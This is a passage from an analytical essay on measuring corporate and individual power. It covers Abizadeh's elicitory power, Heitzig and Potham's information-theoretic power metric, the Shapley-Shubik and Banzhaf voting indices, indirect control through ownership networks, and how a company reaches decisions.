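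Someone forecasting the price of wheat can treat the market as one agent, because doing so does no harm if the forecasts are good. It would do harm in a study of power, because a government can negotiate with a food company over its orders, and the company can refuse, but nobody can negotiate with the market. To exclude the market, an analyst needs a further condition about how the group works internally, such as List and Pettit's requirement that it form judgments of its own and keep them consistent.

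## Whose power a power measure counts

A company can behave like an agent and still not need a separate entry in a list of power-holders, because the list may already include its power under its owner's name. Whether it needs one depends on how the analyst defines power and which entities she counts as holders of it.

### Who can bring about what

*The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh 2023) treats power-to and power-over as the core of two rival traditions. In the power-to tradition, the political theorist Peter Morriss defines power as the capacity "to effect outcomes". In the power-over tradition, Robert Dahl wrote in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

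To effect an outcome is to accomplish it, which takes more than causing it. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh 2025) gives the example of a man who takes out his wallet to give money to a beggar and attracts a thief. The man helped cause the robbery, but he didn't want it and exercised no power. An undercover police officer who shows his wallet to lure a known thief does exercise power. Likewise, if the food company orders too much wheat by mistake and drives up the price it pays, it has moved the market without exercising power over it.

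Abizadeh takes power-to as the basic notion. He thinks people reduce all social power to power-over because they confuse it with the ability to overcome resistance, which Max Weber made central to the subject. But people also achieve things with one another's help. On his definition, an agent's social power is her capacity, within a given social structure, to bring about outcomes with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others. Either group may be empty. The founder of the scanner company, for example, can launch a lobbying campaign with her staff's assistance and despite other shareholders' objections.

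Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, objects that this makes all power exercised through action count as social power. If social power requires neither help nor resistance from others, a woman who moves a boulder by herself seems to have it. Abizadeh could accept that, since he later writes that even lifting boulders depends partly on other people not being disposed to stop it, for instance under the rules of property. Under Kolodny's own definition, which leaves out resistance, an agent has social power if she can bring about an outcome with some people's assistance and thereby affect others, whom he calls *patients*.

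Kolodny's version suits companies better. When the food company moves its orders from Canada to Argentina, Canadian farmers lose income. They haven't resisted anything, and some may not hear of the decision until after the harvest. Abizadeh's definition leaves them out, although they are the people researchers studying corporate power would most want to record.

Under both definitions, the analyst decides whom to name as the agent. She can write that the scanner company is able to lobby with the assistance of its founder, or that the founder is able to lobby with the assistance of the company's staff. Both sentences are true, but they describe the same capacity, so listing it under both names would count it twice.

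### Power without action

Abizadeh (2025) warns analysts against looking for power only among people who give orders. In his main example, a mafia godfather's henchmen know his aims so well that they carry out his wishes before he expresses them. They kill a police officer whom he would have wanted dead, and he never learns that the officer was a threat. Abizadeh calls the godfather's power *elicitory*, meaning the power to get what one favours by means other than one's own intentional actions.

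The henchmen may serve the godfather out of fear, but Abizadeh also imagines a bedridden godfather who can no longer punish anyone, and whose men serve him because they can't imagine doing anything else. In both cases, the outcome would be different if the godfather's preferences were different.

The shell company's owner may have power of this kind. Her lawyer knows she wants income from the building, so he prepares rent increases and sends them to the director without asking her. An investigator looking for her instructions would find none. The founder of the scanner company may not need to vote either, if her directors never propose anything they expect her to reject.

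The political theorists Brian Barry and Keith Dowding would resist this use of the word "power". Barry argued that people who benefit passively from what others do should not count as exercising power, and Dowding calls such benefits "systematic luck". Abizadeh replies that luck doesn't vary with a person's wishes. People whose town has a reliable supply of clean water get what they want every day, but if they came to prefer kombucha, the pipes would still carry water. The godfather's men, by contrast, would change their behaviour if he changed his mind.

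Abizadeh applies the idea to business using the example of a capitalist who owns and controls a giant corporation. The government keeps corporate taxes low because it knows that he would otherwise move the corporation abroad. He doesn't have to threaten anyone or hire a lobbyist. Measuring power by lobbying expenses can therefore overlook the most powerful companies, since a company has less reason to spend money on lobbying if ministers already fear its departure.

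Abizadeh credits this power to the owner, which makes sense when one man owns the corporation and sets its policy. The food company has no such owner. Suppose a small country keeps its tax on milling low for fear that the company will close its mills there. If the chief executive personally came to favour a higher tax, the government would still keep it low, because the board could replace her. But if the mills came to need skilled workers whom only better-funded schools could supply, the company might prefer a higher tax, and the government could safely raise it. The tax rate therefore depends more on the company's policy than on the wishes of anyone in it.

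The company has the power under Abizadeh's test, provided it is an intentional agent. He restricts active and elicitory power to such agents and distinguishes both from the causal power of social structures. Someone who denies that companies are agents could describe the food company as a structure that constrains the government, or look for the power among its shareholders.

Another of Abizadeh's examples seems to support looking for power among the shareholders. Hundreds of small business owners would leave if taxes rose, so the government keeps taxes low. One owner can't leave because of family responsibilities. He gets the tax rate he wants, although neither his actions nor his preferences help cause it. Abizadeh still credits him with power, because he is in the same economic position as the others. If all the owners came to need skilled workers, they would prefer higher taxes, and the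 government would respond.

By the same reasoning, a retired teacher with ten shares in the food company has power over a foreign country's tax rate. This is hard to accept, because nothing would change if she alone came to favour a higher tax. She gets her way only while her wishes match those of the other shareholders, so Dowding's word "luck" seems right. Abizadeh himself suspects that someone whose power rests only on shared preferences is not a proper target for resentment or indignation. An analyst who listed every such shareholder would also count one source of pressure on the government as several hundred thousand power-holders.

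### A measure in bits

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure of a person's power that does not depend on what she actually wants. Heitzig and Potham designed it so that an AI system could aim to increase people's power without guessing their wishes. In all five training runs in a simulated grid world, their robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside for a human, without any information about where the human wanted to go.

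The calculation starts with a list of goals that the person might have. For each goal, the analyst estimates the chance that the person would attain it if she had it, given how other people are likely to behave and how often she makes mistakes. The analyst then applies an exponent to each chance, adds the results and takes the logarithm to base 2:

*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^*ζ*

Here *W* is the person's power in bits, *V*(*g*) is her chance of attaining goal *g*, and *ζ* is the exponent. Someone who can choose between two outcomes with certainty has 1 bit, and someone who can choose among four has 2 bits.

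Heitzig and Potham set the exponent above 1 so that reliable options count for more. With an exponent of 2, a choice between two sure outcomes gives 1² + 1² = 2, or 1 bit. If the two options are instead coin tosses with four different outcomes between them, the person can reach any one of the four with a chance of one half, which gives 4 × 0.5² = 1, or 0 bits.

The software-managed company, which three friends own in equal shares, shows how much the choice of players matters. Suppose the friends vote on whether to add parts for ovens or for coffee machines, and the director carries out the majority's decision. Nobody makes mistakes, delay doesn't matter, and each friend is equally likely to want either project, whatever the others want. A friend who wants ovens gets them unless both of the others want coffee machines, which happens a quarter of the time. Her chance is 0.75, and it would be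 the same if she wanted coffee machines:

log₂(0.75² + 0.75²) = log₂ 1.125 ≈ 0.17

If the analyst treats the company as the only player, the company can have whichever project it wants, so its power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

Now suppose one friend buys enough shares to control the vote. She can have either project, so she has 1 bit. The other two get what they want only if she wants it too, so their chance is 0.5 for each project, and each has log₂ 0.5 = −1 bit.

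| Player | Chance of getting either project | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Each of three equal shareholders | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| The company as one player | 1 | 1 |
| A controlling shareholder | 1 | 1 |
| Each of the other two shareholders | 0.5 | −1 |

The shareholders' figures do not add up to the company's. The three equal shareholders have about half a bit in total, although together they settle the matter for certain. The gap widens with more shareholders. Each of five equal shareholders has −0.08 bits, and each of 101 has −0.78, while the company, counted as one player, still has 1 bit.

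A shareholder's vote can still contribute to the result. Abizadeh describes three assassins who push a car over a cliff when any two of them would have been strong enough. No single push was necessary or sufficient, but Abizadeh counts each as a partial cause because it was needed in some pair that could have pushed the car over. If all three friends vote for ovens, each vote is a partial cause in the same way.

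A figure of −1 bit is in a sense less than no power, because people with no influence can score 0 bits. If the two minority friends knew that the controlling friend always chose ovens, they would have a chance of 1 for ovens and 0 for coffee machines, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits. They would gain one bit without gaining any influence, because the measure combines how much a person can influence the result with how uncertain the result is. Heitzig and Potham combine the two deliberately, since they want AI systems to reduce uncertainty for people, but this makes the measure less suitable for finding out who controls a company.

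*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revises the measure so that individual power can't be negative, by requiring every state of the world, including the present one, to satisfy at least one possible goal. In the friends' example, the analyst would add the goal "no project chosen yet", which is already true and contributes 1 to the sum. If she still ignores delay, each equal shareholder then has log₂ 2.125 ≈ 1.09 bits, the company as one player has 1.58, and each shareholder without control has 0.58. The order of the players stays the same. Heitzig and Potham still get negative values in an appendix where the goals cover only final outcomes.

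### When only humans count

The 2026 paper also combines individual figures into a total for a population. One of its axioms, *individualism*, requires this total to depend only on the power of individual humans. A company is therefore not counted, even if the law treats it as a person. It can affect the total only by changing what people can achieve, as a lock or a road might.

In the simplest version of their formula, which sets the parameter for inequality to 1, the total is

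*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*I*)

where *I* is each person's power under the revised measure. The formula gives most weight to the people with the least power. With three equal shareholders, the total is about −0.50. When one friend takes control, it falls to −0.74, because her gain doesn't make up for the others' losses.

There are good reasons to keep companies out of this formula. If the analyst adds the company as a fourth person alongside the three equal shareholders, the total falls from −0.50 to −0.80, although nobody's position has changed. This fall is bigger than the one the takeover caused. It happens because the formula in effect adds up shortages of power, and every extra entry with limited power adds to the shortage. If companies counted, anyone could change the total by registering more of them.

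Heitzig and Potham also want to protect each person's last bit of choice. With their parameter set to 1, if two people have 1 bit of choice each, no gain to one can make up for taking away the other's. If companies counted as people, the formula would protect a shell company's last bit as firmly as a tenant's.

But the axiom leaves open how to attribute losses of power to companies. If the food company's orders leave farmers with fewer options, the farmers' figures fall and so does the total, but the total does not show who caused the loss. Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate people's ability to influence other people's power, so their paper has no measure of this power-over.

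How much this matters depends on why someone is measuring power. Abizadeh takes from Morriss three uses of the concept: to find out whom one would have to influence, to assign responsibility, and to judge how a society distributes power. Heitzig and Potham's total serves the third use, for which it makes sense to ask only how people fare. But a farmers' union that wants to change the food company's buying policy needs to know whom to influence, and its list will need to include the company.

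Neither paper develops a measure for collective players. The 2025 paper mentions groups of humans only as something that later planning methods might include. In a footnote to the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham suggest an alternative to individualism, which is to measure any group's collective power by its ability to attain collective goals and to base the total on all the groups.

In the friends' example, the alternative would give each pair of equal shareholders 1 bit on the 2025 scale, as much as the whole company, because any two who vote together can have either project. After the takeover, the two minority friends would have −1 bit even as a pair, which shows they can't outvote the controlling friend by cooperating.

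Any set of people counts as a group, so a total across all groups would include each person many times. Three friends form seven groups, if each friend alone counts as one, and each friend belongs to four of them. Eleven directors form 2,047. The collective figures also show what people could do if they acted together, not whether they would. Two directors who despise each other may have 1 bit of collective power and never use it. To find out whether a group acts as one, an analyst would need something like the causal test of collective agency.

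### Three ways to model a company

An analyst who studies people and companies together has three options. She can treat the company *as a player*, with its own possible goals, and leave out the people inside it. She can treat it *as a procedure*, so that only people are players and the company's voting rules and reporting lines are part of the world they act in. Or she can build models at *separate levels*, with one model in which companies deal with governments, farmers and each other, and another for each company, in which its people decide what it will do.

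| Company | Risk if it is a player | Risk if it is a procedure | Risk with separate levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Crediting the rents to a company with no aims apart from its owner's | Mistaking the hired director for the person in charge | Counting the owner's power again as the company's |
| Founder-controlled | Hiding the founder's control of lobbying | Overlooking safety judgments that no one person forms | Counting the lobbying budget once for the founder and once for the company |
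| Widely held | Hiding conflicts among directors and managers | Finding nobody with power over the price of wheat | Adding the directors' power to the company's |
| Software-managed | Counting 401 independent sellers when one supplier shapes all their prices | Leaving out the supplier because it owns no shares | Counting the supplier once for every shop |

Double counting is the most serious of these errors. Suppose the shell company can either renovate its building or leave it as it is. The owner can choose either outcome, so she has 1 bit. If the analyst also lists the company with 1 bit and adds the two figures, the total is 2 bits, which is the power to choose among four outcomes when there are only two. Under another of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, a person's bits from two choices add up when the choices are independent, such as unrelated decisions about two buildings. The owner's bit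 and the company's shouldn't be added because they come from the same choice.

Listing both the company and its owner as players can also produce the opposite error. Heitzig and Potham assume that the players' possible goals vary independently. If an analyst lists the company as the player that makes the decision and the owner as another player, the formula treats the company's goal as a coin toss, independent of the owner's goal. The company gets 1 bit and the owner −1, so the owner appears powerless even though she controls everything.

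Before calculating anything, an analyst can check each pair of entries on her list by asking whether one's aims could change while the other's stayed the same. The shell company can't want to renovate if its owner doesn't, so the two should share an entry. The food company and its chief executive should have separate entries, because the company kept its buying policy when its chief executives changed. But even with separate entries, adding their figures could count the same order of wheat twice.

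Treating a shell company as a procedure works well. The owner acts through the director's signature, and the only difficulty is finding out who the owner is. If the owner never gives instructions because her lawyer anticipates them, the analyst has to ask what the company would do if her wishes changed.

Treating the food company as a procedure is much less satisfactory. Suppose its eleven directors vote on whether to buy Canadian or Argentine wheat, under the same assumptions as for the three friends. Each director gets her way with a probability of about 0.62 and has −0.37 bits of power. A list of individuals would contain eleven people with negative power, none of whom would seem able to decide where the wheat comes from, although the company decides this every year. A single entry for the company, with 1 bit of power over the choice of country, describes its relationship with the farmers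 far better.

That entry wouldn't help a shareholder who wanted to change the board, because she would need to know how the directors vote and who could replace them. Separate levels are therefore usually the best choice for the food company. The company has 1 bit in the market model, and the analyst can use a boardroom model to study how voting power and chains of ownership affect the decision. She can use the boardroom result to predict the company's choice in the market model, but she shouldn't add the directors' bits to the company's, because both figures measure influence over the same purchase.

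The founder-controlled company may need a different model for each kind of decision. On lobbying, the founder and the company should share one entry. On scanner safety, the company can reach judgments of its own and needs a separate entry, so an analyst who gave the founder all of the company's power would be wrong about safety. But if the safety committee avoids conclusions that it expects the founder to overrule, she already has elicitory power over safety, even if she attends no meetings.

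In the software-managed company, the analyst has to model more than the friends' vote on ovens and coffee machines. The software agent sets the prices, and the friends may always be satisfied with them. To tell whether this is power or luck, the analyst can ask what would happen if all three came to prefer lower prices and smaller profits. If the program would keep charging the same until the director changed its instructions, the friends have power over prices only through her. Until she acts, it is a matter of luck whether the prices suit them, as it is with the townspeople and their clean water.

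If the supplier can change prices in all 401 shops at once by changing the program, it also needs an entry, even though it owns no part of the shop. An analyst who modelled each company as a procedure would see this only if she looked beyond the people company law recognises. If she used separate levels, the supplier would appear in the model of every shop, and she would have to make sure her final list included it only once.

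## Who controls a company, and how voting power is measured

An analyst who models a company's boardroom separately from its dealings with farmers and governments needs to know who has *control*, the ability to determine the company's decisions directly or through other companies. Shareholders elect the directors, so most measures of control start from shareholders' votes. But a shareholder with 49 per cent of the votes may be no more powerful than one with 2 per cent, so counting votes isn't enough.

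### How often a vote decides the result

A *weighted voting game* models a vote in which the players can have different numbers of votes. It specifies the players, how many votes each one has, and a *quota*, the number of votes needed to pass a proposal. A group of players is *winning* if its votes reach the quota. A *power index* measures how often one player's choice decides the result.

Suppose Dora and Emil each hold 49 per cent of a company, Faye holds 2 per cent, and the quota is 51 per cent. Nobody can pass a proposal alone, but any two can, because Faye's 2 per cent brings either of the others to exactly 51 per cent. Faye is therefore as useful an ally as Dora or Emil.

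The *Shapley-Shubik index*, published in 1954, is based on players joining a group one at a time in random order. The player whose votes bring the group up to the quota is *pivotal*, and a player's index is the share of all possible orders in which she is pivotal. Here the three players can join in six orders, and the second to join is always pivotal. Each player comes second in two of the six, so each has an index of 1/3.

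The *Banzhaf index* is instead the probability that a player decides the result if all the other players vote yes or no by tossing a coin. Faye decides it when Dora and Emil disagree, which happens in two of the four possible cases, so her index is 1/2. The same is true of Dora and Emil. Dividing each index by the sum of all three gives the *normalised* Banzhaf index, which is again 1/3 for each player.

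For *n* players, the two formulas are

Shapley-Shubik: Σ *t*!(*n* − *t* − 1)!/*n*!
Banzhaf: (number of swings)/2^(*n* − 1)

A *swing* is a losing group that the player would turn into a winning one by joining. The sum runs over all the player's swings, and *t* is the number of members in each losing group.

In the founder-controlled company, the founder has 64 per cent of the votes, so both indices are 1 for her and 0 for everyone else. Another investor could buy 30 per cent of the votes and still never decide an ordinary majority vote. Families can have the same control as this founder. At the end of 2012, the Porsche and Piëch families had 90 per cent of the votes in the German holding company Porsche SE, according to company reports used in *Indirect control and power in mutual control structures* (Karos and Peters, 2015). Investors from Qatar had the other 10 per cent and no power over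 an ordinary majority vote.

### Which index suits companies

The two indices can differ greatly when no shareholder has a majority. Leech (1999), in *Minority Control*, calculated both for 444 large British companies of this kind, using data from 1985 and 1986 that included every holding of at least 0.25 per cent. Leech had to make assumptions about smaller holdings, and the figures below are calculated as if each were 0.25 per cent.

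| Company | Largest holding | Second largest | Shapley-Shubik index of the largest | Normalised Banzhaf index of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Life | 22.2% | 3.5% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Liberty | 22.6% | 22.6% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Securicor | 31.6% | 7.3% | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Bulgin | 31.0% | 22.2% | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Sun Life had many small shareholders besides its largest one, while Liberty's two largest shareholders had stakes of almost exactly the same size. The Banzhaf index reflects this difference, but the Shapley-Shubik index hardly does. Leech counted a company as under minority control if its largest shareholder had an index of at least 0.9. Of the 444 companies, 39 qualified by the normalised Banzhaf index and only 3 by the Shapley-Shubik index.

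Leech concluded that the Shapley-Shubik index was unsuitable for shareholder votes. He wanted an index that broadly agreed with experience, and compared the indices with the stakes conventionally treated as controlling, which were 30 per cent of the votes for the London Stock Exchange and 20 per cent for many researchers. Agreement with these thresholds does not prove that an index is right, because the thresholds could be wrong. Leech acknowledged that nobody had found a convincing way to test the indices, partly because the votes cast at company meetings often reveal little about who is in control.

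The indices give different results because they are based on different assumptions about the other shareholders. Suppose every holding in the food company is tiny except the fund manager's 7 per cent. If several hundred thousand small shareholders each vote by tossing a coin, about 46.5 per cent of the total vote will fall on each side. The fund manager will then decide nearly every vote, so its Banzhaf index is close to 1.

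But small shareholders read the same news and receive the same recommendations. Suppose each of them votes yes with the same probability, and that this probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The fund manager decides the result only if the small shareholders' yes votes make up between 43 and 50 per cent of all votes. The chance of this is 7/93, or about 0.075, which is the fund manager's Shapley-Shubik index.

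Neither assumption is realistic, but the coin-toss assumption is especially doubtful when hundreds of thousands of people hold shares. Leech met this problem when he assumed that the smallest holdings were infinitely small. The Banzhaf index then gave all the power in one company, Berisford, to a shareholder with less than 6 per cent, and he rejected those results. His preference for the Banzhaf index is therefore more convincing for companies with a few dozen substantial shareholders than for the food company.

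Leech also found that if the five largest shareholders had voted together, they would have had a majority in 108 of the companies, but a normalised Banzhaf index of at least 0.9 in 353. Whether they do vote together matters more here than the exact size of any holding.

### Control through other companies

Shareholders are often companies themselves, so the people in control may not appear on the share register. Crama and Leruth (2011), in *Power Indices and the Measurement of Control in Corporate Structures*, reproduce an example from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Xenia owns 60 per cent of two companies, each of which owns 30 per cent of a bakery. Yusuf owns the other 40 per cent of one of those companies, and all of a third company that owns the remaining 40 per cent of the bakery. Multiplying the shares along each chain gives their indirect ownership:

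Xenia: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 36%
Yusuf: 0.4 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.4 = 52%

Yusuf owns more of the bakery, but Xenia controls it because she decides how 60 per cent of its shares vote.

Ignoring such chains can badly distort a power index. Suppose the shell company's owner has four shell companies, each with 4 per cent of the food company. The fund manager has 7 per cent, and the votes of the tiny holdings split evenly, giving 38.5 per cent to each side. A proposal needs more than 11.5 of the remaining 23 percentage points, so it passes if at least three of the five large holders support it and fails otherwise. Each of the five therefore has a Banzhaf index of 6/16, or 0.375. If the analyst merges the four shells into one holding of 16 per cent, their owner decides every vote, and the fund manager's index falls to 0.

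Even a partial link between two shareholders can change a third one's power. In an example from *Control and voting power in corporate networks* (Crama and Leruth, 2005), three companies each own a third of a target company. The first two companies each have three equal shareholders. The third company decides the target's vote when the first two disagree, which happens half the time if all their shareholders vote by coin toss. But if the same person holds a third of each, each company will vote her way three times in four. They will then disagree with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, so the third company's index falls from 0.5 to 0.375, even though the target's shareholdings have not changed.

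In 1994 Gambarelli and Owen worked out how to reduce such a network to the investors at the top. Their method replaces each company's vote with the votes of its shareholders until only investors remain. It can give more than one answer if the shareholdings form a loop. For example, suppose two companies each own 60 per cent of the other, and the law lets them vote those shares. Each company follows its majority shareholder whether both vote yes or both vote no. No investor can decide between the two outcomes, so the companies' managers may make the choice.

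Crama and Leruth use simulation for large networks. Their program assigns random votes to the investors at the top of the ownership chains, passes these votes down, and estimates how much each investor's vote affects the result. If a chain loops back on itself, the program repeatedly adjusts each company's vote to match its shareholders' votes until the pattern settles or the program stops. They ran it five times on 667 companies from a database of firms around the Seoul stock exchange. For 627 of them, the same shareholder ranked as the most powerful in all five runs, which shows that the method is stable but not that it identifies the right shareholders.

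To save time, the program first removes every company that has a majority owner and lets the owner vote the shares that company holds. This doesn't change any other result. The shell company would be removed at this stage, as it should be in a study of power. The founder-controlled company would be removed too, so the analysis would omit any judgments its safety committee makes without the founder. A company with no powerful shareholder stays in the network as the head of its own group, and Crama and Leruth treat it as controlled by its managers.

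### Subtracting power for being controlled

Karos and Peters propose an index that adds up a player's Shapley-Shubik indices for direct and indirect control of every company in a network, then subtracts 1 if others control that player. A wholly owned subsidiary with no subsidiaries of its own therefore scores −1, and its owner gains 1.

They apply the index to Porsche and Volkswagen at the end of 2012. Porsche SE, the families' holding company, had 50.7 per cent of the votes in Volkswagen, which owned the carmaker Porsche AG. Important decisions at Volkswagen required 80 per cent of the votes, so Porsche SE also needed the agreement of Qatar, with 17 per cent, and the German state of Lower Saxony, with about 20 per cent.

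| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Porsche and Piëch families | 1.12 |
| Qatar | 0.53 |
| Lower Saxony | 0.53 |
| Volkswagen | −0.30 |
| Porsche SE | −0.88 |
| Porsche AG | −1.00 |

Volkswagen scores higher than Porsche AG because the index gives Volkswagen 0.7 for its part in controlling Porsche AG and subtracts 1 from Porsche AG's score. The scores always add up to zero, so counting a subsidiary alongside its owner can't inflate the total.

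A score of −1 means only that a company is under someone else's control and controls no other company in the network. Porsche AG could still have had great power over its suppliers. Similarly, the food company would score 0 if it had no subsidiaries and no group of its listed shareholders controlled it, even if its orders had a large effect on the price of wheat.

The index also counts every company equally. The owner of four empty shells would score 4, while the founder of the scanner company would score 1. Karos and Peters calculate that the Porsche and Piëch families scored 2 at the end of 2007, before they acquired a share in the control of Volkswagen. Their score then fell because they could no longer control Porsche AG without anyone else's agreement, and the index gives no extra weight for Volkswagen's size.

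The formula also cannot identify which companies are agents, so the analyst has to decide that before applying it. Suppose an investor owns a holding company that owns three subsidiaries. The investor scores 2.5, the holding company 0.5 and each subsidiary −1. Karos and Peters observe that if the holding company is merely a mailbox, it would be natural to leave it out as a player, which gives the investor 3 and the holding company 0.

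### Mapping control across the world

In 2011 Vitali and colleagues published the first global study of corporate control, covering transnational corporations. Their measure, *network control*, is the economic value of the companies a shareholder can influence through a chain of holdings. Using 2007 data, they found that financial institutions were among the most powerful shareholders.

Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki (2020), in *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network*, raise two objections to this measure. They use a version in which control requires a majority. The first objection is that it misses control that comes from combining holdings. An investor who has 30 per cent of a company and controls a subsidiary with another 25 per cent can outvote everyone else, but she receives no credit for that company under network control. The second is that it counts power twice.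 If the subsidiary has a majority by itself, both the investor and the subsidiary receive full credit for controlling the same company.

One measure extends the Shapley-Shubik index to a whole network of shareholdings. For each company, a program draws shareholders at random until their combined votes exceed 50 per cent, and gives control of the company to the last one drawn. That shareholder can then use the company's votes in other companies. The program repeats this many times and records how often each shareholder ends up in control.

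In one of their examples, three shareholders own 40, 30 and 30 per cent of a company. The shareholder with 40 per cent would have a 1/3 chance of control if the three were unconnected. But one of the others, a woman with 30 per cent, say, also owns half of the third shareholder, which is itself a company. Half the time she controls its votes and has 60 per cent altogether. The rest of the time she has the same 1/3 chance as anyone else:

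1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3

The largest direct shareholder is left with 1/6.

Mizuno and colleagues applied the method to 49 million companies and 69 million shareholders in 2016, using the Orbis database. They weighted each company by its revenue. Counting only direct holdings, BlackRock came first, with expected control over companies with revenues of $1,479 billion. Once they included indirect control, BlackRock fell to 31,340th place. China's government came first with $7,393 billion, followed by Norway's with $2,618 billion. Seven of the top twenty shareholders were governments.

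BlackRock fell so far because it has shareholders of its own. The bank PNC owned 21 per cent, and two Norwegian state investors together owned about 13 per cent. The method assigns BlackRock's votes to whichever shareholder is selected in the random draw, but a bank with 21 per cent of BlackRock may have no say in how BlackRock votes on a food company's directors. Mizuno and colleagues stress that their index measures potential power and doesn't show whether anyone uses it.

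Vanguard's index funds owned 25 per cent of its management company, so the method ranked the funds sixth and the management company 360,167th. If the management company's staff decide how the funds vote, this order is backwards. The top twenty also included HSBC Custody Nominees (Australia), whose name suggests that it holds shares for other people. A global ranking of shareholders can therefore repeat the mistake of listing the shell company instead of its owner.

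Index funds buy shares in every company on a list, which gives their managers votes in almost all listed companies. Mizuno and colleagues cite a finding by Fichtner and colleagues that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, taken together, were the largest owner in 88 per cent of the S&P 500 companies in 2015, although their stakes rarely exceeded 10 per cent. Treating the three as one shareholder makes sense only if they vote alike. If they tend to agree but sometimes vote differently, the analyst should keep them separate and allow for the correlation between their votes.

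### Votes without control

The oldest objection to measuring control by votes goes back to *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means (1932). Economists concluded from it that large companies have so many small shareholders that none has appreciable control. This *separation of ownership and control* leaves managers largely free to run the company. A shareholder with 0.01 per cent of the shares has little reason to supervise the managers, since she would receive only 0.01 per cent of any resulting gain.

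Managers also influence what shareholders vote on. A power index measures influence over a yes-or-no vote on a given proposal and leaves out who writes the proposal. If the food company's managers propose a merger with one of two rivals, the fund manager might be able to block it but not choose the other rival instead. A shareholder who wants to change the buying policy normally has to persuade the directors or replace them.

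Even large investors may not use their votes. According to Leech, many fund managers avoided voting as a matter of policy, and either supported a company's existing managers or pressed them privately. He still considered the funds' voting power real.

A voting record alone can't show how much power a fund manager has over a board. A fund manager that never opposes the board may be passive, or the board may propose only what it expects the fund manager to accept. The godfather in Abizadeh's example similarly got his way without giving orders. If the fund manager announces that it now opposes large bonuses and the board cuts them before the next vote, this reveals power that a count of opposing votes would miss.

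There is some evidence that voting power matters in practice. Crama and Leruth (2005) describe a study of 250 randomly chosen companies listed in London, using data from 1988 to 1993. The Banzhaf indices of the two largest shareholders helped predict a company's annual share returns, while simpler measures of ownership concentration did much worse. This supports the use of the index, but it doesn't prove that powerful shareholders caused the returns, and it is little help in identifying who made any particular decision.

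For the food company, the voting figures are best treated as a limit on what managers can do. They show who could remove the directors, but unless that happens, the directors and managers decide where to buy wheat.

### Power inside a workflow

An analyst can find out who has power between shareholder meetings by studying the company's work. In *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*, Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues draw an organisation's work as a diagram of steps and record which agents, human or software, can perform each one. They treat a group as winning if its members can complete the whole process, so they can use the same voting indices.

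Their bottleneck example has three agents and three steps in sequence. All three agents can perform the first two steps, but only the first agent can perform the last. In the food company, three buyers might all be able to choose a supplier and draft an order, while only one could authorise it. Marino and colleagues compare four measures:

| Measure | First agent | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
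| Usability | 0.407 | 0.296 | 0.296 |
| Gatekeeper | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf (normalised) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

*Usability* measures how much of the work an agent can do, dividing the credit for each step equally among the agents able to perform it. The first agent's share is 1/3 after one step, 1/3 after two and 5/9 after all three, averaging 0.407. The *gatekeeper* measure gives credit for steps that later steps depend on, so it gives no credit for the bottleneck at the last step. The voting indices give all the credit to the first agent, because that agent can complete the process alone and nobody else can complete it without that agent.

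Those indices make the buyer who authorises orders look all-powerful, even if she approves whatever her colleagues draft. The model includes only one goal, completing the process, and its agents perform their steps whenever they can. It therefore shows who could stop an order, but not who chose Canadian wheat over Argentine wheat. It also leaves out the manager who could give another buyer the authority to approve orders. Marino and colleagues acknowledge that they study practical abilities and set aside the powers an institution confers. They add that the indices take too long to compute for large organisations, because the number of possible groups doubles with each additional agent.

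Still, a workflow diagram can show power that a share register can't. In the software-managed company, the register lists three friends with a third of the votes each, so every voting index gives them equal power. A diagram of an ordinary order would show that the software agent can complete every step alone. A diagram of an order above $50,000 would also show the director, whose approval the agent needs. The supplier, which can rewrite the agent's instructions, would appear only if the analyst included program updates as a step.

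## How companies reach decisions

Suppose the widely held food company owns a flour mill that earns $4 million a year. A housing developer makes an offer for the site that would leave the company with $45 million after all the costs of closing the mill. The offer has to pass through several people before anyone can accept it, and each of them affects what the next one knows.

### The path of one decision

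The person who frames a question for a company's directors has some power over their decision. If the company receives an offer for one of its mills and the regional head asks head office "Should we sell the mill or keep it?", the directors can't vote to lease the site, sell a different mill, or switch this one to oats unless someone else raises those options.

The mill's manager knows that a cheap repair might prevent most of the breakdowns, that her engineers disagree about this, and that she has overstated her costs for years because head office always trims her budget. The regional head sees only her cost forecast. The finance department reduces the forecasts for twelve mills to one figure each, and the board receives a short paper that recommends a sale. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon called this *uncertainty absorption*. People pass on their conclusions without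 the evidence, so their superiors can't easily check those conclusions. Some of this is unavoidable, because eleven directors can't take in everything that 60,000 employees know.

Boards often let executives approve smaller deals and decide the larger ones themselves. If this sale goes to the board, the directors can reject it or ask for more work, but most of what they know about the mill comes from the people recommending the sale. The shareholders get no vote, since Delaware law requires one only when a company sells all or nearly all of its assets. They could propose a general policy on closures, but the company may be able to leave the proposal off the ballot. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) recounts that the US securities regulator has allowed companies to exclude proposals about "ordinary business" since 1954. Proposals with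 significant policy implications are an exception, and companies and shareholders still go to court over which proposals qualify.

The board can change its mind until the company signs the contract, but after that the developer can enforce it. Federal law generally makes large employers give 60 days' notice before they close a plant, so the town has time to protest, but it can't veto the closure. Under the *business judgment rule*, courts rarely overrule directors who haven't enriched themselves. The shareholders could elect a new board at the next annual meeting, but the mill might be gone by then.

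### The firm as a single profit-maximiser

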